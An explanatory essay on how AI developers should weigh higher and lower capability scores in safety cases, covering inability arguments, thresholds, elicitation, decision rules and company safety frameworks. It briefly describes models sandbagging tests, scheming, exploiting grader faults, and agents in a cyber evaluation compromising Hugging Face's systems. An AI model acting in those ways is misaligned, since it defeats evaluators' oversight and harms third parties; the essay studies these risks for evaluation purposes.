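# High and Low Capability Estimates in AI Safety Cases: Which to Rely On When They Disagree

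## Why one model gets different capability scores

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They also test whether it does its ordinary work well enough to be useful. A single model's scores on these tests often disagree. It can score close to expert level on one set of tasks and at beginner level on another, and the developer still has to decide whether to release it and what safeguards to put around it.

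### Safety cases and inability arguments

A developer can set out the reasoning behind such a decision in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that their systems were safe by following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s convinced critics that these rules did not push companies to examine their own systems thoroughly, and safety cases emerged as the alternative.

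In a safety case, the developer defines the scope (which model, which users, which safeguards), sets an objective and argues, with evidence, that the system meets it. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer treats the system as unsafe until persuaded by the argument.

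*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety case method in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a cyber attack". Evidence is something like a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects it to the claim. The paper also explains why the method is awkward to apply to AI. Engineers know beforehand what an aircraft should do because they design it to a specification, whereas AI developers discover a model's capabilities after training it. A safety case for a model therefore relies heavily on tests of the finished product.

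What should the argument be? Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possibilities into four kinds, with the help of a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet.
- **Control:** the robber could steal the diamond if free, but is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber could steal it but is firmly committed to obeying the law.
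- **Deference:** the owner hires a security service and trusts its manager's word that the diamond is safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models grew more capable.

Capability scores matter most to the inability argument, which is that a model is safe because it cannot cause a disaster. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer would make this argument. A red team (specialists who play the attacker) first lists the ways the model, or someone using it, could cause a disaster. Nobody can safely test whether a model can make a bioweapon, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that any model capable of the real thing could also do. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of those tasks and shows that it still fails. The 2024 examples of proxy tasks, which look modest now, included scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon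 development and opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

A developer can show that a model has an ability by having it do the task. Showing that it lacks the ability is much harder, because a failure may come from a poor prompt, missing tools or, in more advanced models, deliberate underperformance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that current tests cannot establish an upper bound on capability at all. Clymer and colleagues propose adding a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails those too, a moderate measurement error does not matter.

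That margin has become harder to find. Google DeepMind has published an inability argument of this type, claiming that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises how explicit the argument is. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds a new safety case partly on DeepMind's, lists many objections that would defeat a case resting on inability alone. The new case withstands them by relying mostly on control, and its reviewers see good reason to drop the inability part. This is roughly the shift that Clymer and colleagues predicted, although one case is weak evidence of a trend. The method itself is also disputed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), written from the standpoint of the older field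 of safety assurance, finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have borrowed from that field.

### Capability thresholds

A safety case concerns one system, but developers also publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for handling severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a fuller analysis of the risk. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

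In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that the model crosses none of the thresholds. Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must also explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release.

A threshold like the one about weapons is stated in words, so somebody has to decide which test score corresponds to it. Disagreement between tests matters more when the model is near the threshold. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, even a large measurement error is tolerable when a model is far below a threshold. Close to the threshold, a small improvement on a test could mean real progress towards the dangerous ability.

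### How testers make a score

Making a capability score takes four steps. Testers choose some tasks. They elicit the model's performance, meaning that they use prompts, tools, computing budget or further training to get its best work. They score each run, and they average the results. If the tasks fall into types, the last step is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the model's pass rate on a type of task, and w is that type's weight in the test. The weights add up to 1.

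Suppose a model passes 90% of short tasks, 40% of medium ones and 5% of long ones. It would score higher on test A, which consists mostly of short tasks, than on test B, which consists mostly of long ones, because the two tests weight the task lengths differently.

| Task type | Pass rate | Weight in test A | Points added in A | Weight in test B | Points added in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 0.7 | 63 | 0.1 | 9 |
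| Medium | 40% | 0.2 | 8 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Long | 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| **Score** | | | **71.5%** | | **24%** |

The scores differ only because the two tests have different task distributions. A task distribution is the mix of tasks a test draws on, including their length, difficulty and realism. The model is the same, and neither test contains a mistake. If the developer had set its threshold at 50%, the model would be over it on test A and well under it on test B.

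Real tests always weight their tasks, though their designers rarely state the weights. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that BIG-bench, a collection of 204 language tasks, takes a plain average across them. Each task therefore counts equally, regardless of how often people need it or how serious a failure would be.

A model's average score depends on how the tasks are weighted. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examines METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete, and compares three ways of weighting tasks that are grouped into families of similar tasks. If every task counts equally, a family of 16 tasks has 16 times the weight of a family with one task. If every family counts equally, the two have the same weight. METR uses a compromise based on square roots, which gives the larger family four times the weight. All three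 methods are reasonable, but each averages over a different population of problems.

The right weighting of short and long tasks depends on the danger being assessed. If an attack would take the model weeks of unaided work, long tasks represent it better. If a skilled person would run the attack and ask the model for help with parts of it, a high pass rate on short tasks may already be worrying.

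### Other sources of disagreement

Two teams can give a model identical tasks and still report different scores, often because they differ in elicitation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, rose by a similar amount when the budget went from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test whose usual budget is already generous, nearly doubling the budget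 added 0.3 points. A low score therefore sometimes means that the model ran out of budget, which a tester can find out only by trying a larger one.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's result on one coding test by up to 11%. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the performance is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match the effort they put into eliciting performance to what likely attackers could manage. This is sensible, but it requires guessing who the attackers are and what resources they have.

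The scoring rule can move a result just as far. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source software reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed an automated grader. They would not have merged about half of those changes, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their reviews. Across the five models in the study, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 points below the grader's. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise after feedback.

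An averaging formula can also give one task a large influence on the score. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks about making code run faster, uses a harmonic mean, so a very low result on a single task drags down the whole score. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that one nearly failed task carried 33.6% of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score. Penalising such failures is defensible, but a reader who saw only the final ranking would not know that one task had counted for so much.

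Testers often compare models with people, so the human baseline is another source of disagreement. METR had project maintainers review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved 68% of them. METR therefore counts a model with a raw approval rate of 34% as reaching 50% of the human level. This adjustment reduces the average gap between grader and maintainers from about 35 points to 24. People's performance in a baseline also depends on their expertise, pay, time and whether they may look things up, so "below human level" means little unless the testers describe the people and their working conditions.

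Finally, a test can be too easy. A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer registers improvement. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) checked 60 widely used benchmarks for saturation, based on whether the leading models' scores were statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed, and found it in 29. Saturation can happen quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months". A new model and its predecessor may look equal on an old test and far apart on a harder one. A saturated test is useless for an inability argument, since it shows only that the model has at least the ability the test demands.

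### What more runs can settle

Some disagreement between scores is noise. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, with different prompts and settings, and got averages from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the standard error of a score in this range is about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation without changing the set-up.

More testing reduces this kind of error, but the effect depends on whether testers add runs or questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and enough repeated runs can measure it to any desired precision. Generalized accuracy is how well the model would do on the wider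 population of similar questions. Repeated runs also make this estimate more precise, but some uncertainty remains because the test contains only a sample of that population, and reducing it takes more questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

More runs and more questions of the same types can't settle a disagreement about which tasks represent the danger. With a million runs and ten thousand new questions, the invented model above would still score 71.5% on test A and 24% on test B, with narrower error bars. Choosing between those scores requires an argument that real attacks look more like one mix of tasks than the other, and that argument depends on knowledge of attackers and their methods.

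When a model gets two different capability scores, "higher reading" and "lower reading" are clearer names for them than the common "optimistic" and "pessimistic". Those words are ambiguous in safety work, because a high score is good news about a model's usefulness and bad news about its risk. Which reading a developer should rely on depends on what the developer is trying to show and which mistake would do more harm.

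## Which error each kind of claim must guard against

Developers make two kinds of claim about a model's ability. A risk claim is that the ability is below a dangerous level, for example that the model cannot carry out a cyber attack. A deployment claim is that a model, or a safeguard built on one, performs well enough for a stated use, such as catching enough malicious requests to serve as a filter. When scores conflict, the usual rule is to assume the higher score for a risk claim and the lower score for a deployment claim.

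A developer who underestimates a model's abilities may make a false risk claim, so a risk claim needs an upper bound, meaning evidence that the model can do no more than a certain amount. Deployment claims may instead be false because the developer overestimates the model, so they need a lower bound, or evidence that the model can do at least a certain amount.

### Evidence that supports neither claim

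The same evidence can fail to provide either bound. This is an old problem in physical measurement. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, illustrates it with a speed limit of 100 km/h and a police radar that has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, the police should issue a ticket only when the radar shows at least 107 km/h. The guide calls the interval between 100 and 107 km/h a guard band.

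By the same arithmetic, a haulage company that wanted to be 99.9% sure its lorry had kept to the limit would need a radar reading of 94 or less. A reading of 103 is therefore useless to both the police and the company.

OIML warns that without a guard band, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% when the measurement falls very close to the limit. An example in Lee and colleagues' safety case method has this weakness. An organisation sets its risk threshold at 0.25, estimates its AI system's risk score at 0.18, and accepts the system because 0.18 is lower. If the estimate had a standard uncertainty of 0.05, a common guard band of two standard uncertainties would lower the acceptance limit to 0.15, and the system would fail.

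Widening a guard band means accepting fewer bad items but also rejecting more good ones, so the right width depends on how serious each mistake is.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model's ability exceeds a capability threshold. A false alarm means treating the threshold as crossed when it isn't, and a miss means treating it as not crossed when it is. Let F be how much worse a false alarm is than the correct decision, and let M be the same for a miss.

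| | Ability is above the threshold | Ability is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat as crossed** | 0 | F |
| **Treat as not crossed** | M | 0 |

Treating the threshold as crossed costs (1 − p)F on average, and treating it as not crossed costs pM. The first is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

This is standard decision theory. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same cut-off for approving a factory process. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives it for AI releases in terms of odds. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it should allow the release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100.

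For a deployment claim, let p be the probability that the model's ability exceeds the level the job requires. Let D be the cost of relying on a model that falls short, and H the cost of holding back one that is good enough. Relying on the model costs (1 − p)D on average and holding it back costs pH, so the developer should accept the claim when:

p > D / (D + H)

Suppose the invented model from the previous section, which scored 71.5% on test A and 24% on test B, was being tested on finding serious security flaws in software. Above a true success rate of 50%, the model would be a real help to attackers and good enough for a software company to rely on when checking its own code. The testers have done enough runs to make noise negligible, so the only question is which test resembles real software. Security experts put the chance at 30% for test A and 70% for test B. The model is above 50%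 only if test A is the one that resembles real software, so p is 0.3.

Suppose that, for both claims, the dangerous error is nine times as bad as the other one. For the risk claim, F is 1 and M is 9, so the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Since 0.3 exceeds 0.1, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed. The expected loss is then 0.7, compared with 2.7 if the developer treats it as not crossed. For the deployment claim, D is 9 and H is 1, so the cut-off is 0.9. Since 0.3 is below 0.9, the claim fails. The developer therefore has to add safeguards in case the model can find the flaws, and the software company has to keep its human reviewers in case it can't.

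This may look inconsistent, but nobody has changed their mind about the model. Everyone still thinks there is a 30% chance that it is above the threshold. With these costs, there is a wide range of p in which neither claim succeeds:

| Probability that ability exceeds the threshold | Risk claim | Deployment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | Fails | Fails |
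| Above 0.9 | Fails | Succeeds |

In this example the formula gives the same answer as the usual rule, but it doesn't always. If the experts gave test A only a 5% chance of being the right test, p would fall below 0.1 and the developer could base the risk claim on the lower reading. The answer also depends on how bad each error is. If both errors are equally bad, both cut-offs are 0.5, and the developer should use whichever reading is more likely to be right. If false alarms are worse than misses, the usual rule reverses. That could happen if crossing a threshold triggered an expensive safeguard against a minor nuisance, such as slightly better spam.

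The inputs are hard to find, because nobody has a good estimate of the losses from an AI-assisted catastrophe. The party choosing the numbers also may not be the one who bears the losses. OIML calls the probability of a false acceptance the consumer's risk and that of a false rejection the producer's risk, after whoever usually bears the loss. Similarly, an AI developer bears the losses from its own delays, while the victims of an attack would bear most of the losses from a miss. A developer that counted only its own losses would set M too low and release too much. This is a good argument for having somebody else set the cost ratio before the results come in.

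The probability p is also a judgement, but it doesn't have to be precise. In the example, estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 lead to the same two decisions. The formula also puts an upper limit on the value of further testing. Treating the threshold as crossed has an expected loss of 0.7 times the loss from a false alarm, so for the risk decision, even a test that settled the question would be worth at most that much.

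### Why the highest score is a different rule

A developer could avoid estimating p by always basing its risk claims on the highest score from any test. This rule follows from the formula if a miss is infinitely harmful, because the cut-off is then zero and any test with some chance of being right has to count. If the harm is finite, the rule differs from the formula's and is often worse.

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about choosing between treatments in randomised experiments, proves this using Jensen's inequality. This happens because the highest score is never lower than the score on any particular test and is sometimes higher, so its average must be higher too.

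Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the size of the effect. If N tests are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score overshoots the truth on average by:

overshoot = σ × m(N)

Here σ is the standard error of each test, and m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. m(N) is about 0.56 for two tests, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With a standard error of 5 points, the highest of five scores is about 5.8 points too high on average.

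Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model's true score is 46%. A single test would put the model over the threshold about 21% of the time. With five tests, the highest score averages 51.8%, and the chance that at least one test puts the model over is about 70%. Five more tests would make a false alarm even more likely. A rule based on the highest score therefore penalizes thorough testing and gives developers a reason to test less.

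This bias affects real AI scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was well within the margins of error, but a company that published only the better score would have gained four places without having a better model. The bias helps a developer in marketing but works against it in a risk claim.

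If several tests measure the same thing, averaging them is better than taking the highest, because independent errors tend to cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the tests share. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. If all five capability tests gave the model too small a token budget, their average would be precise but too low. Raising the budget would be better than taking the highest score, which would push the estimate up by an amount that depends on the noise and the number of tests, not on how much the small budget lowered the scores.

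Another option is shrinkage, which means moving a striking estimate partway towards what other evidence suggests. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) argues that this is necessary whenever people select results because they are interesting. If earlier models suggested 40%, a new test gave 52%, and half of the variation in such scores were noise, the shrunken estimate would be 46%. I would be cautious about using shrinkage in risk claims, though.

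 Models improve quickly, and an estimate that leans on their predecessors could hide a real jump in ability.

The highest score may also come from an irrelevant test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, and one of its tests is a multiple-choice biology quiz on which the model scores 95%. Under the highest-score rule, that result stands however poorly the model does on harder, practical tests. Under the decision rule, the quiz counts only as far as experts think it predicts success in the laboratory.

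False alarms do harm too. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, points out in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that crossing a threshold can oblige a developer to build new security measures and delay a release by months, and might cost it investment. It expects that developers in uncertain cases will have an incentive to challenge the tests, or even to go to court. Each false alarm would give them better grounds for doing so and would make the next alarm easier to ignore.

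### When the highest score should win

Sometimes a safety case should rely on the highest score. On a 2024 test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error in software. Researchers at Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Averaging 5% and 71% would understate what the model could do, because the lower score was the result of poor elicitation.

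Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a model has the ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

One success in testing can be much stronger evidence than one failure. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, testers have a 30% chance of eliciting it in one attempt. If it doesn't, they have a 1% chance of recording a success by mistake. One success raises the probability that the model has the ability from 10% to about 77%, while one failure lowers it only to about 7%.

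For a success on a test to show that a model has a dangerous ability, the model mustn't have found the answer online, exploited a fault in the grader or guessed correctly from four options. Testers can check for these problems by reading the record of the run and repeating the test. The task must also require the dangerous ability, because solving a simplified exercise doesn't prove that the model can solve a realistic one.

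A failure can be informative if the testers are good at eliciting the ability. To measure how good they are, Kaur recommends running their procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability, and seeing how often it succeeds. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on a model with the ability and 10% of the time on one without it. A single failure then cuts the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of nine. Kaur finds that laboratories often have suitable reference models but almost never report the success rate, so readers cannot tell how much a failure means.

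Repeated failures count as separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, has carried out one trial in Kaur's terms. A hundred failures by one team may all have the same cause, such as the lack of a tool that nobody thought to provide.

The asymmetry also disappears when the question is how often a model does something. Suppose testers send a model 520 harmful requests to find out whether it gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, and they get one harmful answer. By Kaur's formula, that is evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five on average. One harmful answer proves that the model can give one, but by itself it is little evidence of how often the model will.

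Deployment claims are usually about frequency. A company that wants to automate its customer service needs to know how often a model handles complaints correctly, not whether it can do so once. For such claims, a few failures count for more than many successes. If a developer claims 99% reliability and the model fails three times in 50 representative runs, the claim is doubtful, because a model that reliable would fail three or more times only about 1.4% of the time.

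### Whether tests can give an upper bound

The rule for risk claims assumes that p can be low enough for a claim to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart reject any upper bound from tests, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have elicited a model's best performance. Additional training, tools or a new way of prompting may later let the model succeed where it failed before. A model with parts of a dangerous skill may also gain the missing parts from information supplied while it works.

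Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people. Testers then need to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, rather than everything it could do. They might manage this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as being able to retrain the model or use a version without safety training. The exception depends on attackers not getting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Barnett and Thiergart thought that tests in 2024 fell short of this standard, and that testers might never match a state's resources.

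That exception does not apply to a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. It might use abilities that no human tester has discovered, and it might sandbag (deliberately underperform in a test). Further training on correct answers can sometimes expose sandbagging, but only for tasks where people have those answers.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about relying on tests. Apollo Research wrote in 2024 that the field had no principled way to measure how hard testers had tried or to put an upper bound on ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* draws on experience in safety-critical industries to argue that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment of a black-box model, one whose inner workings are opaque. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares AI systems with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of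 engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing is only one part of the case for their safety.

A decision doesn't require certainty, and engineers and doctors routinely make decisions without it. A developer needs p to be below F/(F + M), and a probabilistic upper bound with a stated margin may be enough to show that. Apollo Research concedes in a footnote that absence of evidence is some evidence of absence.

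Statistics can provide such bounds for the tasks in a test. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, Kaur calculates, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how badly a model might behave over a million queries by extrapolating from the ten worst results in a smaller test. The forecast is therefore sensitive to which queries happened to be in that test.

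Tests for rare harms have to be very large. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and regards a miss as 100 times as bad as a delay. To distinguish a harm rate of 1% from 0.5%, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a harmful answer. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% would take 92,097. Statistical bounds can also be too strict. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) warns that its method may overestimate the failure rate so much that developers abandon safe models.

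A bound also depends on how people will use the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start a model at each step ten times, and it fails every time. The developer wants to say, with 97.5% confidence, that someone using the deployed model has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The developer can say this for at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

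The difference arises in a four-step task where a model has a 1% chance of success each time it attempts a step. If it has to start again after every failure, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes out of 100, and its chance is about 1.8%. An attacker who can save work between attempts is therefore far more likely to succeed with a weak model.

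All these bounds assume that success rates in the test are evidence about success rates in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues must assume that the model's chance of success at each step is no higher in deployment than in the test, which their test cannot check. Kaur proves more generally that if a model misbehaves only in situations that are very rare in the test and very common in deployment, a perfect test record places no limit on the harm.

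Clymer and colleagues propose a large margin of safety, because later improvements in scaffolding could make a model dangerous after its release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes margins that developers express in months of progress or in effective compute, a measure of the resources used in training. Such a margin works only if ability grows gradually enough to give a warning, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt. But they also recommend conservative red lines, so they accept the idea of a margin. They disagree with the probabilistic reply mainly about whether anybody can show that a margin is large enough.

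A margin based on the standard error is too small. The error bars on a score may be 3 points wide, but better elicitation raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points. The margin has to reflect how much elicitation has improved scores in the past and might improve them while the model is in use.

How far the reply succeeds depends on the stakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the testers' methods missed something important, and a 50% chance that the model is above the threshold if they did. Then p is at least 2.5%, however many runs the testers do. That is low enough if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because the cut-off is then 10%, but too high if a miss is 100 times as bad, because the cut-off is then about 1%. In the second case, the testers would need evidence that their methods work, for example from positive controls or independent teams, or the developer would have to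 rely on safeguards as well.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot guarantee inability. Their argument is strongest for models that might sandbag, because a model that deliberately fails tests breaks the assumptions behind every bound described here. The probabilistic reply works best for human misuse of a model that is far below the threshold and has secure weights. The developer can then limit the claim to a fixed period and test again when better elicitation methods appear. Once the weights are public, attackers can keep improving their methods indefinitely, and the developer can't withdraw the model if those methods bring it up to the threshold.

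## What the companies' safety frameworks say about conflicting results

The decision rule needs a probability that the model is over the threshold and an estimate of how bad each error would be. Nobody can know the probability before testing, but a company could fix the severity estimates in advance in its safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not done so.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 15, 2025, and OpenAI has since announced that it will revise it. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17, 2026. All three companies describe their capability thresholds in words, test models against them, and leave the final judgment to people inside the company.

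| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts as crossing a threshold?** | The company's own judgement, explained in a risk report | A finding based on test scores and other evidence | An assessment indicating that the model has reached the level |
| **Must the company show that a model is below it?** | Not since the 2026 rewrite, but it must explain its view | No explicit duty | No, except for one threshold on stealth |
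| **Is there an early warning?** | No separate level, but some thresholds cover what is plausible or expected | Warning scores on automated tests | Alert thresholds slightly before the critical level |
| **Who decides?** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| **Is there a rule for combining test results?** | No | Only a suggestion for models that sandbag | No |

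### OpenAI's warning scores

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

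Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial by outside experts. Company leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

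Suppose the group reviewed the invented model from the previous sections, which scored 71.5% on test A and 24% on test B, and both tests had an indicative threshold of 50%. OpenAI describes the "not crossed" finding only for a model that scored below the indicative thresholds on its automated tests, so a cautious reader would conclude that the score on test A rules out that finding, at least until a deep dive. But OpenAI also wants the finding to reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests are. The framework would therefore also allow the group to decide that test A is a poor test and set its result aside.

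OpenAI tries to get high scores by testing with the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. It still regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

This is a sensible view of testing, but it doesn't fit well with the "not crossed" finding, which is a risk claim and so needs an upper bound. OpenAI could solve the problem by setting its indicative thresholds well below the score it would expect from a dangerous model. It says it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, but it doesn't commit to a specific margin.

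OpenAI also wants its tests to have high precision, meaning few false alarms, and high recall, meaning few misses. Each indicative threshold it sets is a tradeoff between the two, but OpenAI doesn't state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a written rule for conflicting results covers sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Testers should either find a test that overcomes this or use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored otherwise. Using an upper bound is the usual rule for risk claims, though OpenAI lists it only as a potential response to a risk it is still researching.

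Several thresholds also join two descriptions with "or", so a model that meets either one reaches the threshold. For example, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. This rule doesn't help when two tests of the same ability disagree.

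### How OpenAI handled Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the framework before its evidence was complete. After several days of tests on Astra, a model then in development, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Although it had not yet found that Astra was over the threshold, it tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them.

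This was more cautious than the framework required. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and a company can be unable to rule out a crossing that it thinks is unlikely.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test's material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra far outperformed its predecessor. In expert-led assessments, the model also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI reached the same conclusion it would have reached by simply taking the highest score, but on much better evidence.

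One of the two descriptions of the Critical threshold covers attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the expert assessments that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI still had to judge whether success on those two implied success on other systems, and it adopted the higher capability estimate.

OpenAI also had to interpret what the finding required. Under the framework, it halts further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and continued others under stricter controls. On August 28, four days before announcing the finding, it restarted a large training run that it had held back while setting new security requirements. This complied with the framework only if those requirements met a Critical standard, and OpenAI also made that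 judgment.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the two announcements, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. It was partly concerned with training itself. Agents running one of its cyber evaluations had compromised Hugging Face's systems, and a check just before release comes too late to prevent that. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and is working on a framework to codify the practice.

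OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under California's transparency law and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework* in some areas.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Because the company assesses models only periodically, it sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to identify models that might reach that level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold to keep an adequate "safety buffer".

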